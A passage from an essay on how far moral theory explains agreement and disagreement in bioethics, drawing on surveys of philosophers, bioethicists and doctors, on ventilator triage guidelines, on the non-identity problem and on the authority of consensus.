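The order effect makes it harder to interpret changes over time. Among philosophers who took part in both surveys, support for consequentialism fell from 29 to 24 per cent between 2009 and 2020, and support for switching fell from 75 to 67 per cent. The footbridge question was new in 2020, and seeing it first may have put some respondents off switching, so these figures do not show that the people who gave up consequentialism also stopped supporting switching.

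### Abortion, executions and meat

The philosophers also answered questions more practical than the footbridge case. On abortion in the first three months with no special circumstances, 82 per cent thought it permissible and 13 per cent did not. On capital punishment, 75 per cent thought it impermissible and 18 per cent permissible. These majorities are large for a profession that divides into three roughly equal groups on moral theory. Even if every opponent of abortion held the same theory, they would be a minority of that theory's supporters.

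This is the kind of agreement MacIntyre had in mind, but it doesn't extend to every subject. In the same survey, 48 per cent said it was permissible to eat meat, while 45 per cent supported vegetarianism or veganism. Younger philosophers were more likely to be vegans, with a correlation of 0.27.

Belief in God predicted philosophers' views on abortion far better than moral theory did. Its correlation with thinking abortion permissible was −0.65, which is strong for a survey of opinions. Believing that the mind is entirely physical had a correlation of 0.43 with thinking abortion permissible. None of the three moral theories appeared in the published list of the strongest correlations with views on abortion, which went down to 0.35.

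Religion seems to matter less in the tram cases. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers the 2009 survey, gives a correlation of only 0.20 between atheism and switching the tram. Switching was equally correlated with scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories are true. Scientific realism has no obvious bearing on trams, so a correlation of this size probably reflects which kinds of philosopher tend to hold both views more than it reflects anyone's reasoning.

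### Bioethicists

Philosophers who answer surveys about abortion rarely advise on it, but Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed people who are more likely to. They contacted 1,713 people who had spoken at the main American bioethics conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to a US bioethics training programme, and 824 (48 per cent) completed the survey. According to the researchers' online summary, 87 per cent thought abortion permissible, 59 per cent thought clinicians could help patients end their own lives on request, and 15 per cent thought it permissible to offer payment for organs such as kidneys. While 82 per cent would allow parents to select embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition, only 22 per cent would allow them to select for traits such as eye colour.

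Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024), in *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, compare these results with their own survey of 200 scholars, recruited from the authors and editors of bioethics journals, including European ones. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements on sixty issues. The strongest consensus in the American survey was that clinicians may not give life-saving care to a competent adult who has refused it. Räsänen and colleagues found a similar consensus, with 95 per cent agreeing that patients should be allowed to refuse beneficial treatment. The Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood while fully conscious is therefore no longer a hard case for most bioethicists, whatever moral theory they hold.

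One of the American results closely fits MacIntyre's description. Almost every respondent agreed that being unable to see is a disadvantage, but they disagreed about why. 59 per cent thought it would be a disadvantage even in a justly designed society, while 40 per cent thought it was one only because society is unjust. The pattern was reversed for animal research in the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, where most of the scholars agreed on the general question but disagreed about a particular application of it. There, 78.5 per cent rejected the claim that it is wrong to use any animals in biomedical research, but 33 per cent thought researchers could use chimpanzees and other great apes and 52 per cent thought they could not.

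Pierson and colleagues report that bioethicists' normative commitments predicted their views on particular issues. *ASBH and the VIBeS Survey* (Schonfeld 2024), an editorial by the president of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, also notes this consistency. This consistency counts against the claim that people's general moral beliefs make no difference to their verdicts. But a normative commitment can be much narrower than a moral theory. For example, the survey asked when a human being becomes a person. Someone's answer will obviously affect their view of abortion, but a utilitarian and a Kantian can give the same answer.

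Religion made a large difference in both surveys. Fewer than half of the very religious American bioethicists thought abortion permissible. Among the scholars who answered Räsänen and colleagues, 60.5 per cent of theists and 10 per cent of atheists disagreed with the statement that abortion is permissible. For voluntary euthanasia, the figures were 75 per cent and 3.7 per cent. The table repeats the calculation about pairs with these numbers, counting two people as differing if one gives the stated answer and the other doesn't.

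| Answer | Share of each group giving it | Chance that one person from each group differ | Chance that two people from the same group differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ought to push the man | Consequentialists 48%, other philosophers 14% | 48% | Consequentialists 50%, other philosophers 24% |
| Abortion is not permissible | Theists 60.5%, atheists 10% | 58% | Theists 48%, atheists 18% |
| Voluntary euthanasia is not permissible | Theists 75%, atheists 3.7% | 73% | Theists 38%, atheists 7% |

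The rows come from different surveys, so the comparison is rough. Still, a theist and an atheist are more likely to disagree about euthanasia or abortion than two theists or two atheists are. Sharing consequentialism, however, does not make people more likely to agree about the footbridge case. Theists also disagree a good deal among themselves about abortion, so a committee could not guarantee agreement by choosing members of one faith.

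*Secularity, abortion, assisted dying and the future of conscientious objection* describes the link between religion and opposition to abortion and assisted dying as robust across studies. It also proposes that, because most people settled their views on abortion long ago, those views shape what they think about newer issues such as assisted dying. If this is right, people reason somewhat as casuists say they do.

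Views on cases also differ by profession. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists were more likely than the American public to accept abortion but less likely to accept compensating organ donors. Training may explain some of this difference, or people with certain views may be more attracted to the field. They also found that bioethicists are less diverse than other academics and the public, so some of bioethicists' agreement may reflect similar backgrounds.

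The scholars surveyed by Räsänen and colleagues were most divided on questions about transgender people. Asked whether doctors should be allowed to give puberty blockers to children with gender dysphoria, 35 per cent said yes, 33.5 per cent said no, and the rest could not say or did not know enough. The scholars' politics may well predict these answers better than their moral theories do, since the issue divides political parties in several countries and no major theory has an obvious position on it. The published comparison does not break the answers down in a way that would settle this.

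### Doctors and the sense of the sacred

In May 2009, researchers posted a survey to 2,000 American physicians. According to *"Righteous Minds" in Health Care*, they chose the names at random from a register meant to include every licensed physician in the country. Antiel, Humeniuk and Tilburt (2014), in *Spanning our differences*, report that 1,032 replied. When asked about abortion because of a chromosomal defect in the fetus, 56 per cent had no moral objection, 23 per cent had a moderate one and 21 per cent had a strong one. The doctors divided almost exactly into thirds on helping a terminally ill patient hasten her death.

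The doctors also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who thinks that moral judgments draw on at least five kinds of intuition, about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (the sense that some things are sacred and others degrading). Doctors with no objection to abortion or to hastening death gave high scores to care and fairness and lower ones to the rest, while doctors who objected strongly gave high scores to all five. The two groups differed most on sanctity, by 1.2 points on a six-point scale for both issues. A separate study of more than 10,000 American adults found that sanctity was the best predictor of disapproval on thirteen disputed social issues, including abortion, euthanasia and stem cell research.

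These scores are closely connected with politics. In Haidt's research, liberals gave much more weight to care and fairness than to the other three, while conservatives gave all five similar weight. The questionnaire also partly measures religion, since one of its sanctity items is about whether it matters that God would approve of an act. A doctor's sanctity score may therefore partly measure her faith. Antiel and colleagues do not report the doctors' moral theories, so we can't tell from their results whether a Kantian doctor and a utilitarian one would have disagreed.

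They do suggest a reason to expect less disagreement than philosophers might think. On their account, Kant and Mill both belong to a tradition that treats morality mainly as a way to protect individuals, while people outside it give more weight to the community and its shared way of life. If this is the main division over abortion, Kantians and utilitarians will often agree about it. Two philosophers who disagree about the categorical imperative could vote the same way on every hospital policy about abortion, while a devout colleague who had read neither Kant nor Mill voted the other way.

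Haidt also has an explanation of why disagreements about theory do not reappear in cases. He thinks people usually judge a case by a quick intuition and then look for reasons to support it. On this view, people often bring in a theory only after reaching a verdict, so two people with similar intuitions will agree about a case but explain their verdicts differently. Toulmin remembered the commissioners doing this. The psychologist Paul Bloom objects that intuition alone cannot explain moral change, and that deliberate argument helped change people's minds about slavery and women's rights. Haidt accepts that arguments can do this, but thinks they mostly work when other people show us evidence we would not have looked for ourselves. We cannot use the survey of doctors to decide between these views, because we cannot tell from a doctor's scores and her objections to abortion which influenced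 the other.

### How a committee can see disagreement in half its cases

Experienced practitioners give conflicting accounts of how often moral theory leads people to disagree, and all of these accounts may be true. A hypothetical hospital deals with 1,000 moral problems a year. Half its staff are utilitarians and half are Kantians, and for simplicity, they always follow their theories. The two theories imply the same verdict on 950 of the problems and different verdicts on 50.

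Ward staff settle most of the 950 without noticing that they have faced a moral problem. They tell a patient her test results, keep a visitor away from someone's notes, or stop a treatment that a competent man has refused. Only 50 of the 950 reach the ethics committee, perhaps because a relative complained or a junior doctor wanted reassurance. All 50 disputed cases also reach it, because the staff cannot settle them on their own.

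| Who is counting | Cases where the theories agree | Cases where they differ | Rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sees the whole hospital | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| The ethics committee | 50 | 50 | 50% |

A disputed case is certain to reach the committee, while a case on which the theories agree has about a 5 per cent chance (50 out of 950). The head nurse can therefore be right that utilitarians and Kantians hardly ever disagree about patients, while the committee's chair is right that they disagree in half the cases the committee sees. The chair may conclude that the hospital badly needs to settle which theory is correct. But the two rates differ because of which cases are referred, not because the staff are more divided in the committee room than on the wards.

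Selection can also have the opposite effect and exaggerate agreement. If a public commission sent 40 of the 50 disputed cases to another body and decided the rest, its members would agree on 950 of the remaining 960 cases, or 99 per cent. The National Commission passed some of its most stubborn disagreements to a proposed national board, which would have made its members seem to agree more often than they did.

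Everyone in this hospital applies a theory to every case, as the applied model says, yet a visitor would still see the widespread agreement that MacIntyre took as evidence against the model. The high rate of agreement also doesn't show that the disputed cases are unimportant. If most of them are about ending life support and most of the other 950 are about paperwork, the disputed 5 per cent could matter more to patients than all the rest.

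Surveys involve selection too. Räsänen and colleagues chose issues that bioethicists often discuss in their journals. Nobody publishes articles on settled questions, such as whether surgeons may operate drunk, so the answers probably make bioethicists look more divided than they are in daily work. The footbridge case is even more unusual, because philosophers use it to separate people who care only about the number of deaths from people who don't. The correlation of 0.42 in that case probably exaggerates how much theory divides people in a hospital.

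The surveys also ask mostly about general practices, and two people who both think euthanasia is permissible may disagree about a particular patient who is depressed as well as dying. A better test would give several ethics consultants the same detailed cases, drawn at random from a hospital's records, and ask each for a verdict. It would separately record each consultant's theory, religion and politics, and compare pairs who share a theory with pairs who don't. If the theories imply different verdicts as rarely as they do in the imagined hospital, the test would need about 1,000 cases to include 50 in which a utilitarian and a Kantian would be expected to disagree. If the consultants agreed about most of those 50 as well, MacIntyre would have much better evidence that they were not simply applying their theories.

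## Whether agreement on facts and harms is enough

People who disagree about a moral case may share all the relevant values but expect different things to happen. Suppose one doctor thinks a dying patient will be glad to know her diagnosis, and another thinks the news will crush her. If both care only about her welfare, they should find out how similar patients have taken such news, and moral theory will not help them. An optimist could argue that most practical disputes are like this, and that once people agree about what will happen and who will be hurt, they will also agree about what to do.

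Arras gives this argument some support, since he thought that many disputes in clinical ethics and health policy turn on predictions, attitudes to risk, and how much people value different forms of human and animal life, rather than on moral theory. Euthanasia involves several of these. In 1992 the bioethicists Daniel Callahan and Margaret Battin disagreed about a more permissive policy, and Battin asked what other countries could learn about the risk of abuse from the Netherlands, where doctors already practised euthanasia. Better evidence about Dutch patients could have narrowed their disagreement.

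But only the predictions on Arras's list are matters of fact. Two people might agree that legal euthanasia would spare 1,000 patients a year from severe suffering, and that five others would die because their relatives had pressed them to ask for it. They might still disagree about whether the relief justifies those deaths. Brock (1995) adds in *Public Moral Discourse* that some people would oppose euthanasia even if everyone agreed that permitting it would do good overall, because they think it is wrong to kill an innocent person deliberately. He also observes that many people accept euthanasia in individual cases and oppose legalizing it only because they fear abuse. The optimist's argument works for them, since evidence that abuse was rare would remove their objection.

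### Disputes that evidence has narrowed

Evidence greatly weakened one early objection to in vitro fertilisation but left others that didn't depend on it. In the early 1970s Paul Ramsey and the physician Leon Kass argued against attempting the technique, partly because doctors could not rule out serious damage to the children. The first such child, Louise Brown, was born healthy in 1978. Millions more have followed, and few people now object that the technique endangers the child. The Catholic Church still opposes it because it separates conception from sex and often leads clinics to discard embryos.

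Evidence is most decisive among people who already agree on an aim. New York State's 2007 draft rules for allocating ventilators in a pandemic excluded patients on kidney dialysis. The state dropped this exclusion in 2015 because dialysis did not predict whether a patient would die in the short term (Han and Koch, 2020, *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*). By then the state had decided that only short-term survival should count. If it had wanted to save as many years of life as possible, whether a patient was on dialysis might still have mattered.

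Researchers can also discover that a rule defeats its own purpose. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied New York's rules to 674 patients from the spring of 2020. In the simulation, 44.4 per cent of the patients who went without a ventilator would have survived with one, while only 34.8 per cent of the newly intubated patients who received a reallocated ventilator survived. Anyone who supported the rules in order to save the most lives had a reason to change them.

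Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, tested the common assumption that a hospital short of ventilators has to choose between saving the most lives and saving the most years of life. They used the records of 3,707 admissions to a New York hospital system to simulate a shortage with one bed for every two patients. Giving priority to younger patients, in ten-year age bands, saved about 29 more lives and about 3,400 more years of life per thousand patients than a lottery did. New York's rules, which ignore age, saved about 13 more lives and 416 more years than the lottery did. Ranking by age did better on both measures because younger patients were also more likely to survive. Ninety-three per cent of patients under 25 left hospital alive, compared with 50 per cent of those over 85.

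So people who disagreed about whether lives or years mattered more could have supported the same rule. But Herington and colleagues do not report that anyone changed their mind, and their results gave people another reason to disagree, because the rules that saved more lives also tended to produce larger differences between racial groups in the number of lives saved. White patients, who were older on average, gained least from ranking by age.

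### What counts as harm

People who agree about what will happen to a patient may still disagree about whether it harms her. Doctors treating a severely impaired newborn usually try to act in the child's best interests, but Arras points out that this phrase has no fixed content. Suppose everyone accepts, from the same brain scan and prognosis, that a baby feels no pain, will never be aware of much, and could live for years on a machine. Someone who thinks life is good in itself will say that switching off the machine harms the baby. Someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter may see little harm either way. Someone who cares about dignity and human flourishing may want to stop treatment even though the baby is not suffering.

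Many philosophers define a harmful act as one that makes someone worse off than she would otherwise have been. A surgeon who carelessly cuts a nerve harms the patient, because she would otherwise have kept the use of her hand. A nurse who gives a child a painful vaccination does not harm him overall if he would otherwise have caught measles. The definition matches ordinary judgments in most medical cases.

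In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described cases in which agreement on facts and harms is not enough. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so a couple who conceive a few months later than planned will have a different child. An act can therefore affect who will exist as well as how well people live. Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem.

He illustrated it with two medical programmes, only one of which a health service can afford. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would disable the child, and treat those who have it. In the second, they test women who are planning to conceive. Some of these women have a temporary condition that would give any child they conceived now the same disability, and the doctors advise them to wait two months. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born healthy instead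 of disabled. A child with the disability would still have a life worth living.

If officials cancel the first programme, 1,000 children a year will be worse off than they would have been. If they cancel the second, 1,000 disabled children will be born, but the programme would not have made any of them healthy, because their mothers would have waited and had other children. On the comparative definition, cancelling the second programme harms none of these children. Parfit thought the two programmes were equally worthwhile. An official who tried to follow Kymlicka's advice to protect everyone the policy affects might conclude that only the first deserved public money.

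One response is to keep the definition and accept that the first programme is more important, because it helps children who will exist in any case. Another is to change the definition, so that an act harms someone if it puts her in a bad state, such as pain or disability, whatever the alternative was. Cancelling the second programme might then harm the disabled children. But every life contains some pain, so on this definition parents may harm every child they have, and its defenders need to explain why most parents do nothing wrong. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This would mean that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. People who agreed about every harm could then still disagree about which programme to fund.

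The problem also arises in clinics. The seventeen-year-old with HIV who wanted a baby might have infected the child. On the comparative definition, she would not harm the child by conceiving it if its life would be worth living even with HIV. Her case would then not be a conflict between her freedom and the duty not to harm others, although it is natural to describe it that way. Her doctors might still think she should wait, but they would need a reason other than harm to the child.

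None of these answers is a complete moral theory. Officials could fund Parfit's two programmes equally on the principle that fewer children should be born with the disability, whichever children they are. A utilitarian and a Kantian might both agree, but officials would have to limit the principle, because a government could also satisfy it by pressing disabled couples not to have children.

### Whose harm counts

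People on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree about when a fetus could survive outside the womb, when it can probably feel pain, and what an unwanted pregnancy does to a woman. They still disagree about the fetus's moral status, and therefore about how much its death counts against her reasons for ending the pregnancy. Someone who thinks moral status depends on the capacity to feel may change her mind about later abortions after reading new research on fetal pain, but someone who thinks moral status begins at conception has no reason to.

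In Toulmin's account, Thomas Aquinas, the older common law and the US Supreme Court in *Roe v. Wade* all approached abortion by weighing competing considerations rather than by applying absolute principles. Aquinas thought the balance changed during pregnancy, especially around quickening, when the woman first feels the fetus move. Toulmin complained that in later debates one side asserted an unqualified right to life and the other an unqualified right to choose, which made the issue "less resoluble".

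There is some evidence that politics is more polarized than opinion. *Abortion and Religious Liberty*, from the University of Virginia Press, reports that Americans hold many positions on abortion between the two extremes. Yet Fleck (2023) observes in *Teaching Bioethics Today* that state policies have tended to be either very permissive or very restrictive since the Supreme Court returned the issue to the states in 2022. This fits Toulmin's complaint, although party politics could produce the same pattern even if nobody favored absolute principles.

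Weighing the considerations still raises the question of moral status. People who think that a woman needs a stronger reason for an abortion at thirty weeks than at eight usually believe that the fetus matters more as it develops, which is a moderate and widely held view about moral status.

Ho (2015), in *Making Ethical Progress without Ethical Theories*, tries to settle such cases with the rule that anyone who wants to stop another person from doing something must supply a compelling reason. He applies it to a woman who is a month into a pregnancy that she and her partner had planned. She now wants to end it, and her partner wants her to keep her commitment. Ho argues that if the argument is inconclusive, she may do as she wishes. He thinks people can accept this rule whatever their moral theory, because they have agreed to settle disputes by reasoning.

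The rule works well if the dispute involves only the woman and her partner. But Ho also holds that people have to justify their actions when they conflict with someone else's interests. If the fetus counts as someone else, the woman owes a justification too. So the rule gives a clear answer only after people have decided that the fetus's interests don't count, or count for much less than hers.

Even agreement about the fetus's moral status might not be enough to resolve the dispute over abortion. In 1971 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a woman who wakes up to find that strangers have connected her kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless she stays connected for nine months. He is obviously a person with a right to life, but Thomson thought it would still be permissible for the woman to disconnect him. Her critics reply that most pregnant women had some part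 in creating the fetus's need for them. The two sides are then arguing about what people owe to those who depend on them, and further facts about fetal development will not help resolve that disagreement.

People can also disagree about animal research when they agree on the facts. Suppose everyone expects a painful experiment on 200 rats to lead to a treatment that spares 1,000 people a month of severe pain. Peter Singer thinks similar pains matter equally whoever feels them, so he would compare the total suffering on each side and might allow the experiment. The American philosopher Tom Regan, who held that animals such as rats have rights, would forbid it however large the benefit. Someone who thinks only human beings matter would allow it even if the benefit were small.

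Scientists can sometimes end a particular dispute of this kind by making the animals unnecessary. Drug companies used to inject rabbits with product samples to check for fever-causing contaminants. From the 1970s, many switched to a test that uses an extract from horseshoe crab blood. Most people who had objected to using rabbits could welcome the change without agreeing on why rabbits matter. But collecting the blood kills some of the crabs, so the new test was a complete solution only if crabs don't matter too. Chemists have since developed a synthetic version, which should satisfy nearly everyone.

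### One ventilator and two patients

When ventilators are scarce, people may agree about the facts and about who counts and still disagree about what to do. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Everyone agrees that Patient A has a 70 per cent chance of surviving with the ventilator and would then live for 10 years, while Patient B has a 50 per cent chance and would then live for 40.

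| Aim | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 0.7 expected survivors | 0.5 expected survivors | A |
| Save the most years of life | 0.7 × 10 = 7 expected years | 0.5 × 40 = 20 expected years | B |
| Give each patient an equal chance | 50% chance of the ventilator | 50% chance of the ventilator | Whoever wins a lottery |

There is a case for each aim. A doctor who chooses A can argue that her job is to get patients through the illness. One who chooses B can argue that losing 40 years is far worse than losing 10. A supporter of the lottery can argue that each patient stands to lose everything, and that a medical forecast doesn't weaken anyone's claim to be rescued.

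The hospital could also combine the first two aims. Let *s* be the value of saving a life, however long it lasts, and *v* the value of each further year. A then scores 0.7(*s* + 10*v*) and B scores 0.5(*s* + 40*v*), so A scores higher only if

0.2*s* > 13*v*, or *s* > 65*v*.

The hospital should choose A only if saving a life, regardless of how long the person then lives, matters more than 65 extra years of life. If saving a life is worth 20 years, A scores 21 and B scores 30. If it is worth 100, A scores 77 and B scores 70. Medical research could not determine which number the hospital should use.

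The figures also leave out why A has only ten years to live. Wasserman, Persad and Millum (2020), in *Setting priorities fairly in response to Covid-19*, argue that the reason matters. If A is much older than B, B would lose more years and also die younger, so concern for the worse off strengthens B's claim. But if they are the same age and A has a shorter life expectancy because of a disability, A may already have had a harder life. Counting years would then put A at a further disadvantage, and concern for the worse off might favour A. Wasserman and colleagues think reasonable people can disagree about how to weigh these considerations.

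Doctors can face a real version of this choice. *The Pandemic Allocation of Ventilators Model Penalizes Infants with Bronchopulmonary Dysplasia* points out that some adults who need a ventilator are more likely to survive than extremely premature babies, but the babies who survive will probably live much longer. Some American states chose not to count years of life, partly because they feared discriminating against older adults.

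### What the Covid-19 guidelines recommended

During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments and medical societies published rules for such choices. Joebges and Biller-Andorno (2020), in *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage*, compared six European sets and found that they agreed on much. All required doctors to treat Covid-19 patients and others by the same criteria, and none favoured a lottery. But the Swiss and Austrian rules considered only short-term survival, while the German and Italian ones allowed doctors to consider long-term prospects. Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19*, recommended first maximising the number of survivors, and considering years of life only when choosing between patients with similar chances of survival.

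The Dutch rules were unusually detailed. *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (Abma, Olthuis and colleagues, 2023) describes how doctors first exclude some patients, then compare the rest by their chance of survival. If patients are tied, doctors give priority to certain health workers who caught Covid-19 when protective equipment was scarce. If a tie remains, they give priority to patients in a younger age group, and if that doesn't settle it, they draw lots. The table applies several of these rules to patients A and B.

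| Rules | What comes first | Likely result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2015 | Short-term survival, measured in bands, with a lottery within each band | A, or a lottery if both are in the same band |
| Switzerland, 2020 | Short-term survival | A |
| Netherlands | Chance of survival, with age used only to break ties | A |
| Italy, 2020 | Chance of survival and life expectancy | Either |
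| Emanuel and colleagues | Number of survivors, then years of life if the chances are similar | A, or B if 70% and 50% count as similar |

Most of these rules favour A, so different approaches sometimes converge. But two hospitals that followed Emanuel and colleagues could choose different patients if they disagreed about whether 70 per cent is similar to 50 per cent. Emanuel and colleagues accept that there are many reasonable ways to balance saving more lives against saving more years of life, and ask only that people apply the one they choose consistently.

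American states also differed widely. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found 26 states with public guidelines. For the first tiebreaker, six included age and five would consider first come, first served. A patient with moderate organ failure and an illness likely to be fatal within a year would have had high priority in New York but only intermediate priority in Pennsylvania. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied New York's rules and another well-known set to the same 40,439 intensive care admissions. New York's rules put 9 per cent in the lowest category and the other set put 4 per cent there, but only 1.6 per cent were there under both.

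The rules differed most sharply on whether doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to save another. Emanuel and colleagues thought this justifiable and denied that it amounted to killing. In the Netherlands, patients already in intensive care could stay as long as they had a reasonable chance of survival. Wasserman and colleagues were divided. People on both sides can agree about who will live and who will die, but they disagree about whether taking away a treatment is worse than never starting it, a long-standing question in moral theory.

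Shared rules do not remove every difference either. Abma and colleagues asked eight Dutch triage teams to rank invented patients using the national rules. The teams produced similar rankings but differed more often in their reasons, much as Toulmin's commissioners had. Some also added their own considerations to avoid choosing by age. Teams at four hospitals considered a 22-year-old woman who had attempted suicide for the eighth time. Two gave her the first bed, one gave her the sixth, and one refused to admit her.

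### A smaller agreement than a theory

A hospital does not need a complete moral theory to choose between A and B. It could decide, in this emergency, to give priority for ventilators to the patients most likely to survive the illness. Wasserman and colleagues think people with very different theories can accept that saving more lives matters. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, an opponent of utilitarianism, who agreed that "because there are more" is a good reason for helping one group instead of another. A utilitarian who would prefer to count years of life saved might still accept a rule based on short-term survival because doctors can apply it quickly, and a disability advocate might accept it because long-term forecasts leave more room for prejudice.

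The hospital would still be making a general commitment. Brock argues that any reason for a moral judgment picks out a feature that other cases could share. If the committee gives A the ventilator because he is more likely to survive, it must accept the same reason next week when the patient more likely to survive is a drunk driver, or explain the difference. Brock calls such commitments fragments of a theory, and thinks people usually don't need to go on to a complete one. For example, Emanuel and colleagues accept a queue for kidneys but not for ventilators, because kidney patients can survive while they wait. They can defend this difference without deciding between Kant's and Mill's theories.

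Rhodes, in *Pandemic Justice*, objects that the values Emanuel and colleagues rely on, including maximizing benefits, equality and priority to the worst off, are inconsistent with each other. These values certainly favour different patients in some cases. But Ross's duties conflict in the same way, and a person can accept all of them. The hospital needs to decide which value takes priority when they conflict over a ventilator, and it can do so without ranking them for every other purpose.

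If people cannot agree even on that, they may be able to agree on a fair way to decide. Joebges and Biller-Andorno list conditions much like those of Daniels and Sabin, including that everyone the decisions may affect should be able to take part. New York met several of these conditions. According to Han and Koch, the state held thirteen focus groups in 2011 and invited public comments before it issued its rules. But people who have had a chance to take part may still think the result unjust. Disability Rights New York complained to the federal government about the rules in April 2020, according to a letter from the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020).

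They may also dispute who has the authority to decide. After a court ruled in 2021 that legislators must protect disabled people in such shortages, Germany passed a law requiring doctors to consider only current and short-term chances of survival and to ignore age and disability. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in November 2025 because the power to make it belonged to the states, as the Library of Congress explains in *Germany* (2025). The court did not decide whether the criteria were acceptable. Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025).

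A fair procedure is most useful when people already agree about who has a claim. A and B both have one, and either of them, or someone like them, could help choose the rule, but a fetus or a laboratory rat could not. If everyone affected by a decision must have a voice, somebody has to decide whether to appoint a representative for a fetus or a rat, and people who disagree about abortion or animal research are likely to disagree about that too.

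## Whether agreement without shared reasons is justified and lasts

A hospital ethics committee can agree on something wrong, or on a sensible rule that fails when a new kind of patient arrives. Anyone who relies on agreement instead of a shared theory therefore has to explain why agreement supports a verdict and whether the agreement will last when circumstances change.

### Does agreement make a verdict right?

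Walker and Lovat (2022), in *The Moral Authority of Consensus*, argue that a decision can get moral authority from the discussion that produced it. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and set strict conditions for that discussion. Everyone the decision affects must be able to take part, experts must explain their technical terms, anyone may question any argument, and nobody may pressure anyone else. If the participants then settle on something each finds acceptable, even if it is nobody's first choice, Walker and Lovat consider it the best decision for that case. They do not claim that it would be right elsewhere, or that anyone must be able to defend it a century later.

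Walker and Lovat apply this to parents who refuse chemotherapy for a child with an aggressive tumour. If the parents fear the suffering it will cause, and the doctors listen to them and are honest about how often the treatment fails, the two sides may well agree. Agreement is much less likely if the parents believe treatment would interfere with God's will. Walker and Lovat suggest that parents who will not discuss such a belief have arguably excluded themselves from the discussion, and that the state may decide in their place. This might save the child, but agreement would come partly from leaving out the people who disagreed most. Overruling the parents would need some other justification, such as the child's interest in staying alive.

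One objection to treating agreement as justification is that groups have agreed on terrible things. Walker and Lovat reply that male majorities who voted to condone slavery or to deny women the vote had not reached a consensus in the relevant sense. This is fair, because enslaved people had no say and would hardly have agreed. But the reply assumes that everyone affected deserves an equal hearing. A slaveholder would have rejected that principle, so its defenders need a reason for it that does not come from agreement.

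Walker and Lovat are also unclear about what discussion achieves. In one place they say it helps people find out what is true in their situation, and in another they quote the view that it "makes the answer right". If discussion makes the answer right, a group that followed the rules could never discover that it had been mistaken. If it only helps people find the answer, their agreement is evidence that they have found it, but they could still be wrong.

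Agreement can still be strong evidence, and it may be stronger when people have different reasons. Suppose a committee of five considers a question to which yes and no are equally likely to be right, and each member has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly. If they judge independently, the chance that all five are right is about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) and the chance that all five are wrong is about 0.24 per cent (0.3⁵), so the odds that a unanimous answer is right are about 69 to 1. If four of them copy the fifth, the odds are only 7 to 3.

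A Kantian and a utilitarian who reach the same verdict for different reasons are less likely to have made the same mistake than two people who learned their ethics from the same teacher. However, the calculation assumes that each member does better than chance. If a prejudice they all grew up with gives each of them only a 30 per cent chance of being right, the odds are 69 to 1 that their unanimous verdict is wrong.

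Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, argues more modestly that agreement adds moral weight to a recommendation if the group is diverse and well informed, gives every reasonable position a fair hearing, and lets nobody dominate. Critics then have to show what is wrong with the recommendation, but they may succeed. He faults the "Appleton Consensus", a set of guidelines on stopping medical treatment, by this standard. Thirty-three doctors, bioethicists and medical economists from ten countries drew it up in 1988, with no nurses or patients among them.

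Benjamin also warns that people who are keen to agree may end up saying very little. In the 1980s a US presidential commission on medical ethics avoided a split by replacing the idea of a right to health care with a weaker "societal obligation" to provide access. The philosopher Baruch Brody thought it should have set out the rival theories of justice and asked the public to choose. Benjamin would rather a committee admit that it is divided. One hospital committee spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse life-saving transfusions, then gave up on a policy and described the competing principles instead. That was honest, but a pregnant woman's treatment could then depend on which doctor was on duty.

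### What doctors agreed to hide

Doctors once widely agreed that they should not tell patients they were dying. Thomas Percival defended the practice in 1803, and it lasted well into the twentieth century. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the doctors who answered his survey at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to doctors at a university hospital, and 97 per cent of those who answered preferred to tell them. The surveys covered different hospitals, so the comparison is rough, but a near-consensus seems to have reversed in less than twenty years.

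The doctors in 1961 did not need a common theory to agree. One doctor might have feared that a patient would kill herself, while another thought it cruel to take away her hope. But their agreement was weaker evidence than the figure of 90 per cent suggests. They had trained in the same profession and learned its customs from one another, so their judgments were hardly independent. Doctors who never told patients the truth also had little chance to find out how well patients could cope with it.

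Above all, the patients had not taken part. Walker and Lovat could say that the doctors had never reached a real consensus, and Benjamin could say that the group was too narrow. Arras describes a television documentary from the early 1990s that shows how much this matters. Staff on a Japanese cancer ward did not know what to do about a patient who wanted the truth about her illness and talked to other patients about theirs. They could maintain their custom only by separating her from the others, so for the time being they sent her on long walks in the hospital gardens.

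Arras writes that in the United States the principle of autonomy prevailed over this custom only after "a protracted ideological struggle". A moral theory might not have ended the custom sooner. A Kantian who thought lying was always wrong would have condemned it, but Sidgwick, a careful moral theorist, accepted lies that spared a sick person a dangerous shock.

### Criticising a custom from inside it

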